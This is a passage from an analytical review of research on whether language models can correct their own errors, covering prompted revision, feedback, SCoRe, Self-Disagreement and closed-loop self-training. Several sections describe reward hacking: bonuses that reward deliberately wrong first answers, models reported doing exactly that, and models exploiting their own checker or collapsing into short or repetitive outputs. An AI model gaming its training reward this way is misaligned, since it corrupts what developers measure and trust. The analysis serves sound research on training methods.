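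The same small sample weakens Li's main claim, that stronger models make "deeper" errors which are harder to fix. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model, at 94%, and had the lowest repair rate, at 16.7%. With only 30 errors, its true repair rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The experiment used only wrong solutions, so it could not measure break rates, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% for detection.

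Comparing models with people makes the weakness of prompted revision easier to see. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to five language models and to non-expert annotators working through an Amazon labelling service. They then showed both groups their first answers and let them revise, without giving them any new information.

On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, revising raised the annotators' average accuracy from 83% to 88%, while the models' accuracy changed by between -1.4 and +0.5 points. For four of the five models, revising was statistically no better than answering the question again from scratch. On a task of guessing the rating that accompanied a film review, revising made all five models less accurate and the annotators more accurate.

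Tao and colleagues explain the models' failure with an argument similar to the one about closed loops. They argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer without outside information. Their human results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, since the annotators had no outside information either, and a second look still helped them by giving them more time to think. The models also got a second look but benefited less from it.

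### Errors a model fixes only in someone else's message

One reason may be that a model treats its own text differently from a user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the researcher inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the user but leaves its own reply alone clearly knows enough to fix the error. Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

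blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error it has to correct is its own rather than a user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The gap appeared in both the easiest tests, which asked trivial questions, and the hardest, which required multi-step mathematics.

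Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. This fits the pretraining view well, because the models already had the ability and needed only a cue to use it. However, the cue also hints that there is an error, since every item in the benchmark contains one and the researcher adds the word just after it. The results therefore don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

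Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples people choose for fine-tuning. In several widely used collections, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of course. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included errors and corrections. The blind spot fell by 76%, and on the arithmetic problems it fell from 97% to 35%, even though more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics. The model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering. It learned this from data that people selected and another model wrote, which supports the design view.

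Inserted errors are often ones the model would not have made, so the 64.5% figure doesn't mean that models could fix two-thirds of their everyday mistakes if they noticed them. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They knew how to fix at least this share, but may not have known how to fix the rest.

### What happens when the feedback is good

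*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good criticism is enough for models to fix their errors. Models had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error, using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation included it. The models tested included Llama 4 and Claude 3.7, the latter with and without extended thinking.

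The feedback greatly improved accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME problems, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. The best models finished 15–25% short of that level on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

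Jiang and colleagues then examined the questions that Claude 3.7 still had wrong after ten attempts. They attributed 62.8–100% of these failures to the model not acting on clear and accurate feedback, depending on the benchmark and whether the model used extended thinking. Another model classified the failures, and it agreed with human judges on 96% of a sample. The 100% figures for AIME cover very few questions, because the test has only 30. The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Blocking answers the model had already tried helped, but did not fully solve the problem.

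In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested self-correction without help from a stronger model. They showed small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, their own wrong reasoning and the right answer, and asked them to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The models then tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though the models retried only wrong answers and so couldn't make any right answers wrong. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and models with reasoning training did no better than the others. The paper argues that a model that fails with the answer in view would also fail without it. That doesn't quite follow, because writing a hint that conceals the answer is a teaching task, and a model might be better at solving than at teaching.

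More recent models still vary widely in how well they use feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to use software tools under detailed rules, and told them which rules they had broken. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%. Turning on a thinking mode helped some models and made others worse. The paper attributes the declines to models sticking more firmly to a wrong approach.

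### Models that revise while they think

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and much of their revision happens there. Tsui found that their blind spot was small, and in some cases negative, meaning they recovered from their own errors more often than from a user's. On the same tests, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time, and 90.2% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family, reached 90.8% without the cue. Tsui therefore found the blind spot mainly in models without reasoning training.

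A reasoning model has already caught many of its mistakes by the time it is separately asked to revise, so the net-gain formula leaves little room for improvement. If a model is 97% accurate and fixes 20% of its remaining errors, it gains 0.6 points, but a break rate above about 0.62% would turn that gain into a net loss. The measured changes are also small. In Tao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3% on the mathematics questions and from 53.6% to 52.0% on questions about time, and they report a similar pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports a gain of 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, with a break rate of about 0.2%, and no change for o4-mini.

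Some gains are larger. In Zhang's tests, a 14-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 6.5 points on GSM8K. But some of these results are hard to interpret because the models had short limits on thinking. When Zhang tested another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on the same problems, about half of its first attempts ran out of tokens before the reasoning had finished, so results from a second attempt partly reflect the extra time to think.

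The evidence against prompted revision is strongest for ordinary models on tasks where answers are hard to check. It doesn't show that reasoning models fail to correct themselves while working, but their success doesn't show that they learned to do so without help either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero rechecked its work more often as training rewarded it for matching an answer key, and methods such as SCoRe train models specifically to revise. A model trained with an answer key that people supplied doesn't need one when it corrects itself in use.

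## Teaching correction by example and by reward

Prompting a model to check its work often makes its answers worse, so researchers have tried to train models to revise. They can train a model to imitate examples of mistakes followed by corrections, or let it revise its own answers and reward the revisions that work. Both normally need an answer key during training.

### Why imitation fell short

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared teaching correction by example with teaching it by reward. Their main tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. After each answer, right or wrong, they gave the model the same instruction to look for a possible error and rewrite the solution. Before any extra training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on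 the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it corrected only about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

To teach by example, the researchers had the model produce many pairs of attempts at training problems and made two sets of corrections from them. One set, for a method called STaR, contained only the pairs in which a wrong answer became right. The other, for a method called Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. The researchers also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The last row of the table gives the results of SCoRe, their reward-based method.

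| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed (share of all problems) | Broken (share of all problems) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | −11.2 |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | −14.2 |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | +1.8 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
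| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | +4.4 |

The best fine-tuned model gained only 1.8 points from revising, mainly because it broke fewer right answers. Training on STaR's examples of successful fixes led to more broken answers, probably because every example showed an answer changing. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right prevented most of this breakage, but it also discouraged useful changes. The Pair-SFT model trained with these added examples did not fix or break any answers.

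Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. One is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeat it with little or no change. The other is distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training examples, which came from the original model, and the mistakes the model makes after training has changed it. As training went on, the Pair-SFT model became better at correcting a stored set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

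### Two stages and a bonus

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model always works on mistakes it has just made, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a correct second attempt, accuracy on both attempts rose together and the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by fixing a poor first answer or by answering correctly the first time and keeping that answer, so the reward doesn't favour learning to revise.

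SCoRe deals with this in two stages. Stage I rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty (a cost for moving too far from the original model) keeps the first attempt close to what that model would have written. The model can't raise its reward much by improving its first answer, so it has to improve the second.

In Stage II, both attempts earn a reward, r₁ and r₂, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second attempt also earns a bonus for progress:

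bonus = α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10

| First attempt → second attempt | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right → right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Training a model only to increase this total would reward deliberate mistakes. A model that could already answer correctly would score 2 for giving the right answer twice, but 11 for giving a wrong answer and then correcting it.

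Kumar and colleagues do not discuss this temptation, but their method largely removes it by crediting each attempt only with its own immediate reward. The first attempt gets r₁ and no share of the bonus, so a deliberate mistake would cost it 1 and bring it nothing. The temptation would return if the first attempt also received, say, 80% of what the second one earned. Its credit would then be

r₁ + 0.8 × [r₂ + 10(r₂ − r₁)] = 8.8r₂ − 7r₁

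and a wrong first answer would pay better whenever the second was right. The researchers did test an 80% share, but with α = 1. The same sum then gives 1.6r₂ + 0.2r₁, which still favours a right first answer, and that version collapsed into not revising.

When each attempt is credited separately, a second attempt that follows a wrong first answer earns 11 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After a right first answer, it earns 1 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. In both cases, a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more when there is no bonus. The bonus therefore works mainly by making the second attempt count eleven times as much as the first.

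### What the 15.6 points measure

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. This is the difference between the original model, whose accuracy fell 11.2 points when it revised its answers, and the trained model, whose accuracy rose 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The 1.2 slightly understates the improvement in correcting, because the trained model had fewer wrong first answers to correct. The share of wrong first answers that were corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

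Reinforcement learning that rewards a single answer is a tougher baseline. A model trained this way got 61.8% of problems right on its first attempt, but only 59.4% after being asked to revise. SCoRe got 64.4% after two attempts, which is 2.6 points (13 of 500 problems) higher than the other model's first attempt but takes an extra attempt.

The extra attempt may still be a good use of computing. With a budget of 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. However, SCoRe trained the model for only one round of revision, and further rounds added little.

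The results for code were stronger. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, whereas the original model gained only 3 points. These tests also provide some of the best evidence for the mismatch problem. Pair-SFT was nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but it lost 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

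Removing Stage I cut SCoRe's gain on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in Stage II also cut the gain to 2.2 and lowered second-attempt accuracy to 58.4%. Kumar and colleagues take this last result as evidence for on-policy training. However, the comparison does not isolate that factor, because STaR also learns only from successes, while reinforcement learning can make failed attempts less likely as well.

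SCoRe fits the design view fairly well. The model wrote the attempts, but it learned to revise them only after people had supplied an answer key and found a reward that did not cause training to collapse.

### Better examples, same difficulty

Imitation might work if the examples contained the right mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this on two simple tasks, four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They fine-tuned three small models on worked solutions, inserting one to four wrong steps into 20% of them. Each wrong step was followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss excluded the wrong steps, so the models were trained to recognise and repair errors but not to make them.

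The errors inserted into the multiplication solutions were realistic. The researchers collected 100 solutions with real errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial errors for each solution. The artificial errors included the exact real error in 95–99% of cases.

The trained models then had to continue solutions that stopped just after an error. On multiplication, the model built on Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of real ones. On Sudoku, it recognised 94% of inserted errors and 8% of real ones. Sometimes a model flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

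This is probably because real errors depend on their context. An artificial carrying error can appear in a sum the model usually gets right, which makes the error easy to correct. Real carrying errors tend to occur in sums the model is prone to get wrong, and it may be just as prone to get them wrong on a second attempt.

Error training did raise Sudoku accuracy by about 10 points for two of the three models, but it did nothing for the third, and the gains in multiplication were below 5 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not run it on these tasks. Their "real" errors came from a version of each model trained only on clean solutions, so they were close to the tested model's own mistakes but not identical.

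McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a similar gap between trying to correct an answer and succeeding. Activation steering changes a model's internal signals while it writes, in this case to push it off topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rarely did so. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that begin off topic and then recover. The more of these answers they used, the more often the model restarted its own, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

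This may understate what the examples taught, because the steering continued while the model tried to recover. When Llama-3.3-70B continued from an off-topic opening without steering, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. McKenzie and colleagues caution that they tested only one training recipe.

In a third study, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained models on corrections of their own mistakes. They collected wrong solutions from the 4-billion- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3. A stronger model marked an error in each solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. Qwen3 then used the instruction and a worked solution to write a correction, and the researchers kept only the corrections that reached the right answer. They used these for 25%, 50% or 100% of the updates in a training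 run. Any remaining updates came from self-distillation, in which the model, without seeing the solution, learns from a copy of itself that can see it.

The models became better at predicting held-out corrections word by word. But when they had to continue from an error on their own, all three mixtures did worse than self-distillation alone. Training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger. The recovery test used only 25 and 20 held-out questions, and the original models already solved 86–92% of them, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result still suggests that a model can learn what a good correction looks like without learning to produce one when it needs to.

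### Habit and ability

These failures seem to conflict with *Self-Correction Bench*, where fine-tuning on errors and corrections greatly reduced a model's blind spot for errors in its own replies. The results differ mostly because the studies measured different things. The blind spot concerns inserted errors, which Wu and colleagues' models also corrected well. It also involves errors that the model can correct for a user but doesn't correct in its own text.

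The reduced blind spot is evidence that examples can teach a model the missing habit of reconsidering. Examples may help much less when the model doesn't know how to fix a mistake, which may be true of most of the real mistakes in Tsui's tests. The reduced blind spot therefore doesn't show that the model will fix more of the mistakes it makes in ordinary use.

Rewards have a similar limit, because they can only strengthen corrections that a model sometimes makes. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to three models that reason much worse in Korean than in English. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems in Korean rose by only 0.2–3.4 points. When given their earlier wrong solutions, the trained models corrected between 2% and 29% of them, depending on the model and the problems. As the pretraining view would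 predict, Kim and colleagues report that reinforcement learning worked better after fine-tuning had connected Korean questions to the reasoning the models could already do in English.

### Training a model to argue with itself

In SCoRe, the model reviews its answer without being given a reason to doubt it. In ordinary use, a second look often follows an objection from a user or another AI system, and the objection may be wrong. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) found that Qwen3-8B and especially Gemma-2 9B tended to give way whether or not the objection was sound. When Qwen had the right answer and a challenger argued for a wrong one, Qwen finished with the right answer only 53.3% of the time. When Qwen was wrong and the challenger was right, it finished with the right answer 84.1% of the time. For Gemma, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%.

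Abbasloo and Cheng's training method, called Self-Disagreement, has three turns:

1. The model answers the question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer. It does this even when the answer seems correct, and it can't see the answer key.
3. The model returns to its original role, judges whether the opposing answer is correct and then gives a final answer.

Training adjusts the model on its answers and its judgement but not on the objection, so the model can't earn a higher reward by learning to write weaker objections. Apart from penalties for unreadable answers, the reward is

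R = βc_S + 0.4c_v + c_T − 0.5 × (gave way) − 0.5 × (stubborn)

Here c_T is 1 if the first answer is correct, c_v is 1 if the model judged the objection correctly, and c_S is 1 if the final answer is correct. Each is otherwise 0. "Gave way" is 1 if the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and "stubborn" is 1 if it began with a wrong answer, received a correct objection and still ended with a wrong answer. The multiplier β is normally 1, but 2 when the first answer and the objection are both wrong, because the model then has to find a new answer.

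Because the penalties are equal, both kinds of mistake lower the reward by 1.9. A model that keeps a right answer and correctly rejects the objection earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4, but if it wrongly accepts the objection and changes its answer, it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that starts with a wrong answer and correctly accepts a right objection earns 1.4, but if it wrongly rejects the objection and keeps its answer, it gets −0.5.

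Under this formula, a model never earns more by getting its first answer wrong than by getting it right. If both the first answer and the objection are wrong and the model still finds the right answer, it earns at most 2 + 0.4 = 2.4, the same as for keeping a right answer throughout. Abbasloo and Cheng still report seeing models in their own code get the first answer wrong so that there is something to correct. They therefore checked first-answer accuracy, which did not fall.

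The researchers chose questions of intermediate difficulty so that each model would have both right answers to defend and enough wrong ones to correct. Each original model attempted each of 2,629 candidate questions 32 times, and the researchers kept those it solved more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time. This left 476 questions for Qwen3-8B.

### Better judgement or more stubbornness?

Abbasloo and Cheng tested the results on 327 other questions with 17 challengers, including the model itself and recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also trained both models with their own version of SCoRe, using the same questions and answer keys.

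| Model and training | Ends right when only its first answer was right | Ends right when only the challenger was right | Overall accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.3% | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 25.1% | 93.2% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% | 54.0% |
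| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% | 67.4% |

Self-Disagreement raised overall accuracy by 12 to 15 points, but the trained models became much less likely to accept a correct objection. Qwen3-8B's accuracy still rose, partly because cases where only the model was right were more than twice as common as cases where only the challenger was right. With better challengers, the same change could lower accuracy. Against GPT-5.6-sol, the challenger with which the original Gemma had been most accurate, Self-Disagreement lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%.

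Switching answers less often doesn't explain the whole gain. In another test, the researchers gave the original and trained versions of Qwen3-8B the same first answers and the same objections, written by Gemini-3.8-flash. The trained model kept right answers 78.0% of the time, up from 30.6% for the original, and accepted right objections 73.4% of the time, down from 97.0%. The average of the two rates rose from 63.8% to 75.7%. The researchers also biased the original model towards keeping its answers until it switched as rarely as the trained one. The original model's accuracy was still 12.4 points lower, so the trained model was better at choosing when to switch.

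However, having the model argue with itself did little to improve its answers. Across nine public benchmarks, the original Qwen3-8B averaged 53.3% on its first answers and 50.0% after considering its own objections. After training, the averages were 55.6% and 55.9%. As with SCoRe, training mostly stopped the second answers from being worse than the first. When neither the first answer nor the objection was right, the trained model reached the right answer only about 4% of the time, hardly more than before training.

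Abbasloo and Cheng also varied the source of the objections. Training with the larger Qwen3-14B as the opponent raised Qwen3-8B's average on the nine benchmarks by 5.1 points, compared with 5.9 when Qwen3-8B raised its own objections. A fixed objection with no specific content still produced a gain of 2.7 points. The reward, which relied on an answer key and weights that people chose, had more effect on what the model learned. When the researchers kept the whole exchange but rewarded only the first answer, the model gave up right answers on 14.0% of all questions, compared with 1.0% under the full method and 10.3% before training. Raising the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2 made the model accept more right objections but keep fewer right answers.

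SCoRe did not produce this skill. It improved the models' first answers but left them about as likely to abandon a right answer when challenged. On one measure, Qwen3-8B did so on 12.2% of all questions after SCoRe, slightly more than before training. The comparison somewhat favours Self-Disagreement, since its models had been trained on objections and on the test's instruction to judge them. The SCoRe run was also much shorter than the original SCoRe run, with 250 training steps for Qwen3-8B instead of 3,000. But removing the request for a judgement did not help the SCoRe models, so an unfamiliar instruction is unlikely to explain the result.

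## Training a model on its own judgement

SCoRe and Self-Disagreement both needed an answer key during training. In a closed loop, the model writes answers, judges them itself without a key, and trains on the ones it approves. This often raises accuracy, at least for a while, even though models frequently fail to recognise their own mistakes and, by the data-processing inequality, their labels can't hold more information about the truth than their weights do.

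### Why a closed loop can work

Judging an answer can be easier than producing it, as with the SAT problems on which revision worked so well. Suppose a model gets 31% of its answers right and, when it checks them, accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 248 of the 310 right ones and 207 of the 690 wrong ones. About 55% of the kept answers (248 out of 455) are right, so training the model to imitate them should raise its accuracy from 31% towards 55%.

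Even a fairly poor check can help if it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If it accepted half of each, the kept set would still be 31% right and the model would gain nothing. Improving a model this way doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the ability to check was already in the weights and training only uses it to improve the answers.

The calculation assumes that the model gets a given question right on only some of its attempts. If it always solved 31% of the questions and always failed the rest, the kept set would still be 55% right, but every right answer in it would be to a question the model already solved reliably.

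Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the filtered answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example it is about 24 points. They measured it in base models from several families by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the same model score each answer once. On school arithmetic and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any checking method, although they got some answers right. With the more reliable methods, filtering moved larger models a greater share of the way from their original accuracy to a perfect score.

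Filtering barely helped models of any size on factual questions. Qwen2-72B answered 41% of them correctly, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. This would be expected if a model needs the same fact to check an answer as to give it.

The results for 4×4 Sudoku are more surprising, because a completed grid is easy to check, yet only the largest models improved. Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, while the 7-billion-weight version stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen many worked examples of checking in mathematics during pretraining but few for Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

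Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. For four Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap on school arithmetic fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The two smaller models also improved more in the first round than filtering could account for, because fine-tuning had taught them to put their answers in the required format. Comparing only accuracy before and after training would have made this look like better reasoning.

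### Logic puzzles with and without an answer key

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, Google, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of what a closed loop loses. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is who from what the characters say about themselves and each other. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder. Most training puzzles had two or three people, while the test puzzles had up to eight.

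In the basic method, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if enough of the verdicts were "right", typically 60%, and as wrong if enough were "wrong". The researchers discarded the other answers. Preference tuning then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. In a second method, the model criticised and revised its answers, and each training pair was a rejected answer and the accepted revision that followed it. For comparison, the researchers also used the true solutions to label the answers.

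| One round of training | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Own verdicts, best threshold | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Own verdicts with revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The 1-billion-weight model's score hardly changed, and three of the four thresholds for accepting an answer made it worse. The 12-billion-weight model gained 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 when it used the answer key. The "best threshold" figures slightly overstate the closed loop's performance, because picking the best threshold from test results requires the test answers.

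Three rounds on the same puzzles raised the 4-billion-weight model's score further, to 44.1%. One round on puzzles with two or three people, followed by one on puzzles with four or five, brought it to 44.8%. With the answer key in both of those rounds, it reached 53.3%, 8.5 points higher than the closed loop. The researchers did not give the 12-billion-weight model a second round with the key, so its near-tie might not have lasted.

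However, the model didn't need the key in both rounds. It also reached 53.3% when it used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and the key only on the harder ones. With the order reversed, it reached 48.0% at best. At least for this model, the key mattered most on the harder puzzles.

The quality of the model's judgement helps explain these results. Qi and colleagues gave two of the models 50 right and 50 wrong answers to judge. Before training, the 4-billion-weight model accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, which is hardly better than guessing. After one round, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Training only on solving puzzles had also made it better at judging solutions, which would make the labels for the next round more accurate. The 1-billion-weight model improved less, from accepting 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones to accepting 18 and 11. The samples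 are too small to give precise rates, but the model that judged better after training was also the one that gained more.

Self-training mainly made the 4-billion-weight model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Over three rounds, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The pretraining view predicts this pattern for closed loops.

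Results were weaker with other model families and on other tasks. On the same puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% in a closed loop and to 30.6% with the key. When Gemma 3 4B trained on its own verdicts about open-ended mathematics and science questions, it gained 1.6 points on one set of competition problems, 2.9 on problems with tables and nothing on school arithmetic. Doubling the training data from 20,000 pairs to 40,000 brought little further improvement and lowered two of the scores.

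### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Reinforcement learning can use a model's own judgement without asking the model to grade its answers. *TTRL* rewards an answer for matching the majority of the model's attempts. This works when the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that majority answers were more accurate than single attempts on three test sets.

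He and colleagues worked out what such a reward does to the model's answers. Let p be the probability of the favoured answer, which earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0, and let β be the weight of the KL penalty. If the reward and the reference model stay fixed, training settles at

new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.39, so an answer that the model gives 60% of the time rises to 4.43/(4.43 + 0.40), or about 92%. If the new model then becomes the reference, a second round raises it to about 99%. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. If the favourite is wrong and the right answer had a probability of 30%, the first round cuts that to about 6%. This effect is called sharpening, because outputs the model already favours become more likely at the expense of all others.

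Average accuracy can still go up. Imagine 100 questions on which the model gives its most common answer 60% of the time. That answer is right on 70 of them. On the other 30 it is wrong, and the model gives the right answer 30% of the time. Average accuracy starts at 51%, rises to about 66% after one round and approaches 70% with more. The whole gain comes from the 70 questions, while accuracy on the other 30 falls from 30% to almost zero.

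In this idealised case, training would stop at 70%, because GRPO makes no update when all the attempts agree. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so changes made for one affect the others. Because the reward measures only agreement, a model that answered "7" to every question would receive the maximum reward.

Other methods reward confidence directly. One uses the probability the model gave to the whole text it wrote. Others use low entropy, meaning that the model's next-token predictions are concentrated on a few options. These rewards also sharpen the model, but each has a loophole. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer scores 35% and a hundred-token answer about 0.003%. Entropy rewards average over the tokens, so a model can raise them by repeating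 predictable phrases.

### Why the gains don't last

He et al. tested five of these rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the answer key. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward for agreement kept rising. The probability reward made answers too short, and the entropy rewards made them repetitive. The model declined more slowly with majority voting and a reward called self-certainty. Even when the researchers combined the most stable settings they had found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

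To see how training affected individual questions, they also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

He and colleagues conclude that the timing of collapse depends on the model's starting point and not on engineering choices. Their results support the claim about the starting point better than the claim about engineering. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning examples, but fell almost to zero by step 200 for a base model from the same family. A Llama base model failed by step 40, and its fine-tuned version lasted longer. But changing the batch size or the number of attempts per question also changed when collapse happened, sometimes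 by a lot. The order in which seven models failed stayed roughly the same.

The models that lasted longest also gained the most from ordinary training with an answer key, so a short closed-loop run could help developers choose a base model at less than a fifth of the cost of full training. He et al. describe this test as needing no answer key, but they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the reward drops below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires a key.

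The model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The researchers attribute this to small sets changing the model's behaviour only locally, and they found that a model trained on 32 problems had moved less than half as far from its starting point as one trained on 512. This stability on small sets makes majority voting a reasonable way to adapt a model to a particular test just before it takes the test. Training on the 40 questions of one mathematics competition, without their answers, improved the model's results on that competition and on AIME.

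When He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, training on them still improved accuracy on both competitions. This makes it hard to say why small sets help, since the improvement can't have come from correct labels. The model may have learned something more general, such as the answer format, which accounted for part of the gains in *Mind the Gap*.

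He et al. argue that outside checks escape these limits, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model changes. The argument is good, but their experiment doesn't test it. They trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and based the reward on the model's own verdict on whether its sum was correct. The accuracy of these verdicts dipped at around step 200, when the model began to exploit its own check, then recovered and settled above 50%. Meanwhile, the model kept getting better at the puzzles and ended well ahead of a model trained on an entropy reward.

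He and colleagues class this reward as external, but the model being trained gave the verdicts, so the loop was still closed. The experiment is better evidence that a closed loop lasts longer when answers are easy to check, though the model must still be able to check them. The 1.7-billion-weight base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

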